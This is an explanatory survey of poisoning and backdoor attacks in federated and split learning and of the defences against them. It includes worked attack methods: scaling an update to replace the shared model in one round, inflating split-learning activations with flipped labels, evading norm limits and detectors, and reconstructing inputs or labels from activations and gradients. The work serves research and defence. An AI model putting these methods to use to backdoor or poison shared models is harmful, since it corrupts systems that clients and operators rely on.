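# Poisoning attacks and their detection in federated learning and split learning

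## How federated learning and split learning train a model

Federated learning and split learning train one neural network on data that stays with many separate owners, such as phones or hospitals. These owners are called clients, and a central server coordinates them. In federated learning, each client trains a full copy of the model and sends the server the resulting change in its weights. In split learning, each client runs only some of the model's layers and sends the server the outputs of the last one. The server never sees the training data in either system, which gives a malicious client an opportunity to corrupt the model. In federated learning, such a client can alter every weight of the model it returns, while in split learning it has a few layers and their outputs to work with. The server also has different information to check in each system, so both attacks and defenses may differ.

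Federated learning and split learning both use ordinary neural network training, but they differ in who carries out each part of it. A neural network is a stack of layers, each with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A training step runs a batch of examples through the layers (the forward pass) and uses a loss function to score the output against the correct labels. It then works backwards through the layers (backpropagation) to compute the gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each weight to reduce the loss.

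### One federated round

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning with phones in mind, whose photos and typed text are useful training data but often too private to collect. Their algorithm, federated averaging, proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the weights $w_t$, picks a random subset of the clients and sends each of them a copy. Client $k$ has $n_k$ examples. It divides them into batches of size $B$, goes through the whole set $E$ times, and after every batch $b$ takes the step

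$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta$ the learning rate, or step size. The client then returns its final weights $w_{t+1}^k$. The server knows where the client started, so this amounts to sending the model update $w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. To finish the round, the server averages what came back, giving more weight to clients with more data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k,$$

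with $n$ the total number of examples.

Averaging the weights of separately trained networks is generally unreliable, but it can work when the networks start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks on different sets of 600 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. When the networks started from different random weights, their average performed badly. When they started from the same weights, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging therefore gives all clients in a round the same starting model. This also matters for security, because every update in a round is a change from the same starting point, so the server can compare the updates and look for odd ones. Robust aggregation rules, which limit the effect of outliers, depend on this shared starting point. The original federated averaging paper treated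 clients that "send corrupted updates" as a practical issue beyond its scope, and the plain average puts no bound on what one client can contribute.

### One split learning step

Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, proposed split learning for owners of data who lack the computing power to train a large network. They cut the network at one layer, the cut layer. The client keeps the layers up to the cut (the bottom model) and the server keeps the rest (the top model). One training step then goes as follows:

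1. The client runs a batch through the bottom model.
2. It sends the server the activations, meaning the numbers that the cut layer outputs for each example, together with the labels.
3. The server runs the activations through the top model and computes the loss from the output and the labels.
4. The server backpropagates through the top model, updates it, and returns to the client the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations.
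5. The client carries on the backpropagation from there and updates the bottom model.

Clients train the bottom model one at a time. When a client has finished with its data, the next one gets the model's current weights and continues training from them. The weights can come directly from the previous client, or as an encrypted file from the server or a third party.

Running the bottom model and then the top model gives exactly the same output as running the whole network, and by the chain rule of calculus, the gradients on the way back are also the same. Gupta and Raskar prove by induction that training across the queue of clients produces the same weights as training on one machine, provided that the data arrive in the same order and the starting weights are the same. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, a single machine reached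 92.45% accuracy and the split version reached a nearly identical 92.43%.

Clients and servers exchange messages far more often in split learning than in federated learning. A client that makes five passes over 600 examples in batches of 10 takes 300 training steps. In federated learning, it sends the server one message after the last step. In split learning, it sends a batch of activations at every step, and the server sends back a gradient each time. The split learning server therefore sees the client's contribution example by example, though only as activations from the cut layer.

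Split learning requires much less computation from each client than federated learning does. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018), in *Split learning for health*, compared the methods with 100 clients training a VGG-type network on CIFAR-10. Each client needed 29.4 teraflops of computation under federated learning and 0.1548 under split learning. Which method uses less bandwidth depends on the number of clients. In a test with a larger network, split learning needed 6 GB per client and federated learning 3 GB when there were 100 clients, but with 500 clients split learning needed 1.2 GB and federated learning 2.4 GB. A federated client has to transfer the whole model however little data it holds, whereas a split learning client's traffic shrinks with its share of the examples.

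### Four forms under one name

The procedure above is the sequential form with shared labels, which papers often call "vanilla" split learning. Three other arrangements are also called split learning or are closely related to it.

In the U-shaped form, which Gupta and Raskar described, the network wraps around so that its last layers are back on the client and the labels never leave it. *SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as three parts, with the head and tail on the client and the backbone on the server. The client runs its data through the head and sends the activations to the server, which runs them through the backbone and sends the result back. The client then runs the result through the tail, compares the prediction with its labels and computes the loss. The gradient travels back from tail to backbone to head, so each batch crosses the network connection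 four times. Afterwards the client passes the head and tail to the next client in the queue. Vepakomma and colleagues recommend this form when the labels are sensitive, as with a patient's disease status. However, the server can't check the client's gradients against the labels or the loss, because it receives neither.

In the vertical form, clients hold different features of the same records, and the server usually holds the labels. Vepakomma and colleagues give the example of a radiology centre with scans and a pathology laboratory with test results, whose data a third institution combines for diagnosis. *SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in three steps. Each client $i$ runs its features of record $k$ through its own bottom model to get an embedding $E_k^i$ (another word for activations). The server combines all clients' embeddings into one vector, usually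 by concatenating them, and trains the top model on that vector and the label. It then sends each client the gradient for its own embedding. The clients work in parallel and do not share their bottom models, and each prediction uses embeddings from several clients.

In plain split learning, only one client works at a time while the others wait. *SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020) combines split learning with federated learning so that clients can work in parallel. All clients run their bottom models at the same time and send activations and labels to a main server, which returns the gradients. At the end of each round, a separate "fed server" averages the bottom models, as in federated learning. SplitFed's two versions differ at the main server. Version 1 keeps a separate top model for each client during the round and averages these too. Version 2 keeps a single top model and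 updates it with one client's activations after another, in random order. Thapa and colleagues add that either version can run without sharing labels if the model is split into three parts, as in the U-shaped form.

| Form | Features | Labels | Loss | Client's layers | Server's layers | Clients work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Client | Client | Client | All | None (averages updates) | In parallel |
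| Sequential, labels shared | Client | Client, sent to server | Server | Bottom model | Top model | In turn |
| U-shaped | Client | Client | Client | Head and tail | Backbone | In turn |
| Vertical | Spread over clients | Server | Server | Own bottom model | Top model | In parallel |
| SplitFed | Client | Client, sent to server | Server | Bottom model, averaged each round | Top model | In parallel |

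Some of these differences disappear when all participants are honest. Dachille, Huang and Liu (2024), in *The Impact of Cut Layer Selection in Split Federated Learning*, show that version 1 of SplitFed produces the same model updates as federated averaging, wherever the cut lies. *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (2023) shows that sequential split learning follows the same update rule as a federated scheme in which clients train one after another. In these two schemes, splitting the model changes who performs each computation and which values are sent, but not the mathematics of honest training. A dishonest participant can tamper with those computations and values. Version 2 of SplitFed is an exception because its accuracy depends on where the cut lies. With an early cut, Dachille and colleagues found it clearly better than federated averaging when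 clients hold different kinds of data.

Papers use the term "split learning" differently. Dou and colleagues reserve it for the vertical form, and in their "standard" setting clients train in parallel. In *SafeSplit*, Rieger and colleagues describe split learning as sequential and study the U-shaped form. Both papers propose a defence, but Dou and colleagues state that the *SafeSplit* defence cannot run in their standard setting.

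The term "vanilla" is also used inconsistently. Vepakomma and colleagues and the survey *Split and Aggregation Learning for Foundation Models Over Mobile Embodied AI Network* (2026) use it for a protocol in which the client sends its labels along with the activations. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, a review of attacks on split learning, use it for one in which the client has the features and the server has the labels. They classify VILLAIN as an attack on this protocol, while Dou and colleagues treat it as an attack on the vertical form. The abbreviation SFL stands for SplitFed in one paper and for sequential federated learning in another.

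Confusing these forms of split learning matters because a result for one may not hold for another. A client in U-shaped split learning can change the labels on its examples, while a client in vertical split learning has no labels to change and must first guess which records belong to which class. A defence that inspects the server's weights after each client's turn cannot work when clients do not take turns.

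### How much of the model a client holds

In federated learning the answer is all of it. In split learning it depends on the network and on the cut. Rieger and colleagues list the parameter counts for the U-shaped models in their experiments, from which the clients' share follows:

| Model | Head | Backbone | Tail | Held by clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9,536 | 11,166,976 | 5,130 | 0.13% |
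| Wide-ResNet50 | 9,536 | 66,824,704 | 204,900 | 0.32% |
| MicronNet | 824 | 411,192 | 3,010 | 0.92% |
| GoogLeNet | 124,736 | 5,475,168 | 10,250 | 2.4% |
| VGG11 | 1,920 | 9,224,064 | 4,199,946 | 31% |

With ResNet-18, a common image classifier, a federated client would train and return about 11.2 million weights. The U-shaped client trains 14,666 of them. Clients train a similarly small share of most models in the table, because the early layers of image networks have few weights and the final layer is often small. With VGG11, the clients' share is 31%, almost all of it in the tail, because so many of the model's weights are near the output. If VGG11 were instead cut only once, after the head, and the server held everything else, the client would hold 1,920 weights, or about 0.014%. The client's share of the model can therefore be tiny in one split system and much larger in another, even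 when both are described as "U-shaped".

A client's share of the weights is also a poor measure of its influence on training. The U-shaped ResNet-18 client holds almost none of the model, but during the client's turn, every gradient used to update the server's 11 million weights comes from a loss that it computed.

### Poisoning, backdoors and the two measures of harm

Poisoning is the corruption of training through false data, labels, activations, gradients or weights. Khan and Michalas divide it into data poisoning and model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training examples and then follows the protocol. The attacker may attach wrong labels ("dirty-label" poisoning), or leave the labels correct and subtly alter the inputs so that the model learns the wrong features ("clean-label" poisoning). In model poisoning, the attacker manipulates the numbers that training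 produces. In federated learning, these are the weights a client returns. For split learning, Khan and Michalas also include the activations and gradients that pass between client and server.

Attackers also have different goals. Some use untargeted poisoning to make the model worse overall, for instance by flipping labels at random or giving every example the same label. Others use targeted poisoning to change particular predictions, such as making the model mistake one class for another without affecting the remaining classes.

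A backdoor is the most selective kind. The poisoned model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker has chosen, and then it gives the answer that the attacker wants. Rieger and colleagues write this as

$$F^*(x) = \begin{cases} L_A & \text{if } x \text{ contains the trigger} \\ F(x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $F$ is the clean model, $F^*$ the backdoored one and $L_A$ the attacker's target label. The trigger can be a mark added to the picture, such as a small red rectangle. It can also be something that occurs naturally. One of their backdoors makes the model label cars in front of a striped background as birds. In the vertical form the trigger need not be in the picture at all, because a malicious client can add it to the activations it sends.

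The usual measure of an untargeted attack is the accuracy drop. *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the test accuracy without the attack minus the test accuracy with it. If a model scores 80% after clean training and 65% after poisoned training, the drop is 15 percentage points. Khan and colleagues prefer this to the accuracy after the attack alone because accuracy varies between models and cuts even without an attack, so a weak model would otherwise look like a badly attacked one.

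The accuracy drop is nearly useless for measuring backdoors, since a good backdoor doesn't change the model's predictions on clean inputs. The attack success rate is used instead. It is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class (Rieger and colleagues call it backdoor accuracy). In their undefended CIFAR-10 runs, the striped-background backdoor succeeded on 59.3% of triggered inputs and a backdoor with an added mark on 100%, yet accuracy on clean images was 66.6% both times. A low success rate doesn't necessarily indicate a backdoor, because a clean model can also misclassify triggered inputs as the target class. Rieger and colleagues point out that the rate for a clean model is often a little above zero.

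Results also depend on how the data are distributed across clients. The data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when each client's set is like a random sample of the whole. McMahan and colleagues define this as a client's local loss equaling the global loss in expectation, and call everything else non-IID. Real clients' data are mostly non-IID, since one person's photos are not a random sample of everyone's. This matters for detection because honest clients with unusual data can look like attackers.

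Experimenters create the unevenness artificially, in different ways. Rieger and colleagues give each client a main class and draw a set fraction of its data, the IID rate, from all classes and the rest from the main class alone. At their default rate of 0.8, with ten equally common classes, the main class makes up about 28% of a client's data and each of the others about 8%, which is fairly mild. Dou and colleagues use "non-IID" to describe how little the clients' sets of features overlap, because their clients hold features of the same records. Identical sets count as IID and fully separate sets as the most extreme non-IID case. A defence that does well on "non-IID data" in a vertical study can therefore handle clients that hold different features of the same records, but it may not have been tested on clients whose data come mostly from one class.

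## What the attacker controls and what the server sees

A malicious client can corrupt the shared model only through the messages it sends. In federated learning, the attacker sends the weight changes it wants as its update, while in split learning it has to find activations and labels that cause the server to make those changes to the server's layers. These messages are also most of the evidence the server has for detecting an attacker.

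### Replacing a federated model in one round

Federated learning has no step that checks whether an update came from honest training. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) lists what an attacker controls on a compromised device: the training data, the training procedure, the weights the device submits, and whether its behaviour changes between rounds. Control of the submitted weights matters most, because the client can send any vector of the right length.

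Simply training on backdoored examples and returning the result works poorly. The average dilutes one client's contribution, and the shared model soon forgets the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues get around this by scaling the update up in advance. Suppose that the server averages $n$ clients with equal weight, that every client starts from the weights $w$, and that the attacker wants the shared model to become $w^*$. The attacker sends

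$$w + n(w^* - w).$$

The server's division by $n$ undoes the multiplication, and the new average is

$$w^* + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}(w_k - w),$$

where the sum runs over the honest clients. Late in training, honest clients change the model very little and their changes partly cancel, so the average lands close to $w^*$. With a single weight, take $w = 2$, $w^* = 3$ and ten clients. The attacker sends $2 + 10 \times (3 - 2) = 12$, the nine honest clients send about 2 each, and the average is $30/10 = 3$.

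When the server weights clients by how much data they hold, the multiplier is the total number of examples in the round divided by the attacker's number of examples, according to *Attack of the Tails* (2020). An attacker with 1% of the examples would need a multiplier of 100.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, of whom the server picked ten per round. The server divided the sum of the updates by 100, so the attacker multiplied its update by 100. A single attacker, picked in one round, immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100%. The rate then fell gradually as honest training continued, and accuracy on ordinary images did not drop. Poisoning the training data without scaling the update did not plant the backdoor in a single round. Over many rounds, an attacker who controlled 1% of the participants and scaled its updates did as well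 as one who controlled 20% and only poisoned the data.

The scaled update is conspicuous because its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is $n$ times that of $w^* - w$. A server that can see individual updates could shrink any whose norm exceeds some limit $S$ to that limit, and one client could then move the average by at most $S/n$ per round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues answer that the attacker can scale its update only up to the limit, since partial replacement still produces a working backdoor. The attacker can also add a term to its training loss that penalises whatever the server's detector treats as unusual. They argue that a malicious update can easily go unnoticed because honest clients with unusual data also send updates that differ widely.

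*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement, a one-round attack, as highly effective but less realistic in practical systems. The slower alternative is to send modest backdoored updates over many rounds, but if there is only one attacker, honest training may gradually remove the backdoor between those updates. The one-round attack is therefore best understood as showing how much a federated client can do when nobody limits its update.

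### How a split learning client reaches the server's weights

A split learning client cannot send $w + n(w^* - w)$ for the server's layers, because the server computes the updates to those layers itself. The client can still influence those updates, and an example with a very small top model shows how.

Let the top model be one linear layer with weights $W$. It turns an activation $a$ into one score per class, $z = Wa$, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p$ that add up to one. Let $y$ be the label written as a list with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, work out the gradient for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification:

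$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = p - y, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = (p - y)\,a^\top.$$

The first quantity is the output error. The gradient for each weight is the error at that weight's output times the activation at its input. If the client supplies both the activation and the label, only $p$ depends on the server's own weights.

Suppose there are two classes, the activation is $(1, 2)$, the server predicts $(0.7, 0.3)$, and the true label is class 1. The table gives the gradients produced by four messages. The last two messages multiply the activation by 100.

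| Activation | Label | Output error | Gradient, class 1 weights | Gradient, class 2 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | True | (−0.3, 0.3) | (−0.3, −0.6) | (0.3, 0.6) |
| (1, 2) | Flipped | (0.7, −0.7) | (0.7, 1.4) | (−0.7, −1.4) |
| (100, 200) | True | About (0, 0) | About (0, 0) | About (0, 0) |
| (100, 200) | Flipped | About (1, −1) | About (100, 200) | About (−100, −200) |

Training subtracts the gradient, so the honest message raises the weights for class 1 and lowers those for class 2. The flipped label does the reverse, and more than twice as strongly, because the server had assigned a fairly high probability to the correct class. However, every entry of the output error lies between −1 and 1, so no choice of label can make the error large.

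The activation has no such limit. Multiplying it by 100 also multiplies the scores by 100 (the example has no bias terms), which pushes the server's predicted probability for class 1 close to 1. With the true label, the error and the gradient then nearly vanish, so the attacker must also flip the label. With the flipped label, the error is close to its maximum and the activation is 100 times larger, so the gradient is about 143 times larger than with label flipping alone. The server can see the activations, so it can cap their size or rescale them before use. Like the scaled update in federated learning, this attack works best against a server that does not check the size of what it receives.

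The structure of the gradient also limits the attacker. The entries of the output error add up to zero, and only the entry for the labelled class is negative. With one example, the attacker can therefore choose the activation and the label, but can't freely choose every weight change. With ten classes and activations of 512 numbers, the layer has 5,120 weights, while the attacker chooses 512 numbers and one label per example. It can build up more complicated changes by combining many examples in a batch and repeating over many batches. In a top model with several layers, each change also depends on server weights that the attacker doesn't know.

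Split learning also differs from federated learning in that the attacker doesn't know the other party's weights, whereas a federated learning server sends every client the current weights. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a setting in which neither party has access to the other's architecture or weights. Without them, a split learning attacker can't calculate the effect of its messages exactly. The gradient it receives for its activations shows how a small change in each one would affect the loss, and some attackers train substitute models to estimate what the gradient doesn't show.

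The returned gradient can also reveal labels to a client that has none. Li and colleagues study vertical split learning with two classes, such as whether a person who saw an advertisement bought the product. The server returns a gradient equal to $(p_1 - y)$ times a vector that does not depend on the label, where $p_1$ is the predicted probability of a purchase and $y$ is 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise. The gap between $p_1$ and $y$ is usually larger for purchases than for non-purchases, so purchases tend to produce longer gradients. The sign of $p_1 - y$ also differs between the classes, which makes their gradients point in different directions.

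Li and colleagues measured this leakage by AUC over the first 500 training steps on an online advertising dataset. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen purchase gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-purchase, and random scoring gives 0.5. Guessing labels from the gradient's length alone gave an AUC above 0.9. Guessing from its direction gave an AUC of 1, but this method used the gradient of one known purchase as a reference. These attackers followed the protocol and only tried to learn labels, but a poisoner in the vertical form could use the same information to choose which records to corrupt.

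### The U-shaped client sends the gradient itself

U-shaped split learning has no such bound on the output error, because the client computes the loss and sends the server a gradient with respect to the backbone's output. If the backbone's last layer is linear, the server computes that layer's weight gradient as $g\,b^\top$, where $g$ is the vector the client sent and $b$ is the layer's input.

Suppose $b$ is $(1, 2)$. A malicious client can send $g = (70, -70)$, which gives weight gradients of $(70, 140)$ and $(-70, -140)$. It can also send $(5, 5)$, which no label could produce as an output error in the earlier example, and the server has no labels to check it against. Rieger and colleagues therefore assume that a U-shaped attacker can change the head, the tail, the activations, the gradients and the loss function. They consider this a stronger threat than an attacker in split learning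 where the server computes the loss.

The U-shaped client still can't write new weights directly into the backbone. The server multiplies $g$ by activations from its own layers, applies its own learning rate, and can limit the size of any gradient it accepts. The client has more control than in split learning with shared labels, but less than a federated client whose update the server accepts unchanged.

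Sequential training gives an attacker more direct control over the client's own layers than federated averaging does. The next client starts from the exact weights the attacker passes on, with no averaging to dilute them, so the attacker can insert $w^*$ without scaling. Later clients may train the change away, but the server doesn't see the transfer and has no update whose norm it could check. SplitFed averages the bottom models, so the scaling formula applies again, but only to the client's part of the model. In Khan and colleagues' study of SplitFed, the attacker has this control over its bottom model but cannot directly alter the server's layers.

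### Why the server receives activations, and how many

The server needs the cut layer's output for every example because that output is the input to the server's first layer. It never needs the client's weights, because only the client's part of the computation uses them.

The server also needs the activations to stay separate. Li and colleagues describe the returned gradients as a matrix in which each row is the gradient for one example's activation. If the server averaged or shuffled the rows, the client could not match them to its examples and would compute the wrong weight changes. In federated learning, the server needs only an average, so it can work without seeing any single example's contribution.

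In split learning, the amount of data a client sends depends on where the network is cut. ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million weights, so a federated client sends that many numbers per round, however many images it has. If the cut layer outputs 64 grids of 16 × 16 numbers for each image, a split learning client sends $64 \times 16 \times 16 = 16{,}384$ numbers per image. One federated update is therefore as large as the activations for about 680 images.

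Singh, Vepakomma and colleagues (2019), in *Detailed comparison of communication efficiency of split learning and federated learning*, give general formulas for the traffic in both directions. With $N$ weights in the model, a federated client transfers $2N$ numbers per round, half of them down and half up. With $m$ examples, $q$ numbers at the cut and a share $\eta$ of the weights on the client, a split learning client transfers

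$$2mq + \eta N$$

numbers for each pass over its data. The last term is the bottom model that it hands to the next client. For 600 images and a bottom model of 9,536 weights, this comes to about 19.7 million numbers, against 22.4 million for a federated round. Five passes would cost the split learning client five times as much, and the federated client no more than one. *USPLIT-VQA* (2026), which applies the U-shaped form to answering questions about images, puts the overhead of keeping the labels on the client at a factor of two.

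Nearly all of a split learning client's traffic is activations. *FedLite* (2022) counts what a SplitFed client uploads in one iteration as its bottom-model weights plus the batch size times the activation size. With the same cut and batches of 64, the upload is about 1.06 million numbers, less than 1% of which are weights. A defence that inspects only the clients' weights would ignore almost everything they send.

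A cut is "deeper" when it lies further from the raw input. The depth is a design choice. A deeper cut puts more layers on the client and often makes the activations smaller, because image networks tend to have smaller grids of numbers in later layers.

### What the server can inspect

The table lists what a malicious client can set directly and what an honest server can inspect. SplitFed has two rows because its main server and its fed server receive different data.

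| Form | Malicious client sets | Server sees each example's activations | Labels | Each client's weights | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Every weight in its update | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Federated, secure aggregation | Every weight in its update | No | No | Only the clients' sum | Yes |
| Sequential, labels shared | Activations, labels, bottom model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
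| U-shaped | Activations, backbone gradients, head and tail | Yes | No | No | No |
| Vertical | Its own activations | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SplitFed, main server | Activations, labels | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SplitFed, fed server | Bottom model | No | No | Bottom model only | No |

Some of these entries depend on who runs the system. In the sequential form, a server that relays the clients' weights unencrypted would see the whole model. A company that runs both of SplitFed's servers and pools what they receive would also see the whole model.

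A plain federated server receives each client's full update but no information about individual examples, so it can check whether a client's weights moved in an odd direction but not which image caused it. A split learning server receives a row of numbers, called activations, for every example, and often the example's label, but usually no client weights. It also knows exactly how its own layers changed, because it updates them itself. In *HealSplit*, Xie and Lyu (2025) attribute the weakness of federated defences in SplitFed to the lack of complete client updates, and they built a detector that looks for suspicious groups of activations instead.

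Khan and Michalas point out that a server that sees activations and labels but not the raw data cannot independently verify that a label is correct. If a client sends an activation that resembles those of cat images with the label "dog", the server might suspect a flipped label, but it can't look at the image to confirm. It also can't tell whether the client computed the activation from a real image using the bottom model or made it up.

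Secure aggregation hides much of the evidence a federated server could use to detect poisoning. This cryptographic method lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates without learning any single one. A simple version uses random numbers that cancel. If two clients have updates of 5 and 3, they agree on a secret random number $r$, and one sends $5 + r$ while the other sends $3 - r$. Neither message reveals anything useful alone, but they add up to 8.

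Secure aggregation protects privacy, since updates can reveal training data, but it also hides attackers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that the server can no longer detect that the sum includes a malicious model or find out who submitted it. The server also cannot detect the scaled update's huge norm unless clients prove something about their updates before they are summed. Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* that adversaries may still get around the privacy protection by colluding or by exploiting partial gradient information.

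Split learning can't use secure aggregation for activations. Sums work because addition is linear, as *TL++* (2026) explains for secret sharing. The top model is nonlinear and needs each activation separately, so random numbers that cancel in a sum would corrupt the forward pass. SplitFed's fed server only averages bottom models and could in principle use secure aggregation, but this would not hide the activations sent to the main server. Shabbir and colleagues describe protecting the activations with homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted numbers. This requires more computation and prevents the server from checking the activations for anomalies by ordinary means.

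### The points of attack

Xie and Lyu sort attacks on SplitFed by what the attacker changes. Label poisoning shifts the label, $y' = (y + \delta) \bmod C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. With ten digits and $\delta = 1$, a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0. Data poisoning changes the input but not the label. "Smashed-data" poisoning adds a perturbation to the bottom model's output activations. Weight poisoning changes the client's weights before the fed server averages them, and multi-vector poisoning combines several of these attacks.

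What a malicious client can poison depends on the form of split learning. U-shaped clients can also poison the gradients they send to the server, whereas SplitFed's main server computes its gradients itself when it has the labels. Vertical clients can poison only their inputs and activations, and *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026) notes that changing the activations alone can be enough for a backdoor. In federated learning, clients don't send activations, so every attack reaches the server as a change in the weights.

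These categories of attacker control overlap. In split learning, a poisoned image affects the server's layers only through the activation and label that the client sends, so a client that can send any activation could reproduce that effect without poisoning an image. Controlling the activations therefore gives an attacker at least as much influence over those layers as controlling the inputs.

The results in *HealSplit* seem to contradict this. Xie and Lyu trained ResNet-18 on MNIST with ten clients, two of them malicious, and plain averaging. Accuracy was 96.9% without an attack. Changing the inputs reduced it to 10.1%, about the level of guessing, but changing the activations left it at 96.9%, probably because the perturbation they used was weak. Poisoned inputs also corrupt the training of the client's bottom model, which may account for part of the difference. The comparison doesn't show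 that activations are a safe channel, since an attacker could choose a more damaging perturbation.

*Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning* (2023) observes that no component of SplitFed verifies the quality or security of the training data. In its threat model, however, a malicious client can't change how the fed server averages the models and has no access to the other clients' data.

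A malicious federated server can replace the model it sends to clients for training. A malicious split learning server can change its own layers at will, and the gradients it returns determine how every client's bottom model is updated. Khan and Michalas describe an attack that puts a backdoor into the server's layers after training, without tampering with data or gradients. Much of the work on poisoning assumes an honest server. Rieger and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that a server operator is identifiable and has a reputation to protect, while clients are mostly anonymous mobile devices.

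### The privacy cost of inspecting activations

A server that inspects activations for poisoning has in its hands the information it would need to reconstruct the client's data. Shabbir and colleagues give the basic method. Given an activation $z$ and the bottom model $f_c$, the attacker searches for an input $\tilde{x}$ that would have produced it:

$$\min_{\tilde{x}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_c(\tilde{x}), z\big) + \lambda R(\tilde{x}).$$

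The first term measures the mismatch between the two activations, and $R$ favours plausible inputs, such as smooth images. A server without the bottom model can train a substitute for it or a network that maps activations back to inputs. An early cut makes this easier. In the ResNet-18 example, a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers and its activation has 16,384, so the activation is large enough to keep all the image's detail.

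Federated updates also leak information, but each update combines many examples. Zhao and colleagues recovered every label correctly on three image datasets, using the fact that only the correct class has a negative output error. Their method requires a separate gradient for each example, which an ordinary federated server doesn't get. A split learning server always receives activations one example at a time.

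Moving the cut deeper protects the input better in some tests. *Unveiling the Depth-Performance Dilemma in Split-Federated Fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) trained a separate network at each possible cut to guess the input tokens (words or pieces of words) from the activations. Reconstruction got worse with depth in both GPT-2 models and Llama-3-8B. The paper attributes this to the fact that further blocks of layers cannot add information about the input. That limit applies to any attacker, but the paper measured reconstruction with a fairly simple one, which guesses each token from the activation at that position alone.

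A stronger attacker would also use the gradients. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier attack, BiSR, that first guesses the text with a trained network and then adjusts the guess until it matches both the observed activations and gradients. The paper's own attack uses the gradient to find candidate tokens and the activations to choose among them. A cut that looks private when tested with activations alone may therefore be less private during training.

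Image models have the same problem at deep cuts. *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) tested a server that follows the protocol and only tries to learn from what it receives. On CIFAR-10, at a cut the paper counts as deep, the server reconstructed images with a mean squared error below 0.025 in both the basic and U-shaped forms. It also inferred over 98% of the labels in the U-shaped form, which is meant to keep labels on the client. Earlier passive attacks had failed in the same setting. *TL++* states that a malicious server, which can tamper with training, can reconstruct inputs even at deep cuts.

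One practical way to choose a cut is to test each candidate with an attack that tries to reconstruct the input images. *PrivaDE* (2025) does this and accepts a cut when the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, falls below 0.3. At that level, people should not be able to recognise the image. *USPLIT-VQA* reported an SSIM of 0.796 for reconstructions from its split model, which is better than the 0.988 for federated learning but still far above the *PrivaDE* threshold. A cut that passes the test may also fail against a stronger reconstruction method.

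Choosing where to cut the model can involve a tradeoff between privacy and resistance to poisoning. A deeper cut tends to expose less of the input, but it also gives a malicious client more of the model to corrupt. Khan and colleagues measured larger accuracy drops when SplitFed clients held more layers.

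## Why defences that compare clients lose their footing

A federated server can't see its clients' data, so most of its defences compare the clients' updates and limit the influence of any that stand out. This works only if the honest clients' updates are estimates of roughly the same thing, which they aren't in most forms of split learning.

### Four rules and one attacker

Suppose five clients send updates for a single model parameter: 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and −10, the last from an attacker. Their mean is −1.16, so plain averaging moves the parameter in the wrong direction. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove that if the server adds up the updates with any fixed non-zero weights, a single attacker who knows the other updates can set the result to any value.

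The median is the middle value, 1.0. If the attacker sends −1,000 instead, the mean falls to −199.16 and the median stays at 1.0. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applies this to a whole model by taking the median of each weight separately. It also studies the trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. Dropping one value at each end leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, with a mean of 1.0. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean requires the server to choose how much to drop. The share dropped at each end must be at least the share of malicious clients, so the server needs an upper limit on that share.

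Yin and colleagues prove how close these rules get to the best possible weights. Let there be $m$ clients with $s$ examples each, and let $\alpha$ be the malicious share, which must be below one half. For a strongly convex loss (one shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point), the error with the median is of the order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sm}} + \frac{1}{s},$$

leaving out logarithms and the number of weights. The trimmed mean removes the last term, but its proof needs a stronger assumption about how rarely gradients take extreme values. No algorithm can improve on the first two terms. The first doesn't shrink when more clients join, as long as the malicious share stays the same. In a test on MNIST with 40 clients, 5% of them relabelled every digit $y$ as $9 - y$. This reduced accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8% with plain averaging, but the median kept it at 87.2% and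 the trimmed mean at 86.9%.

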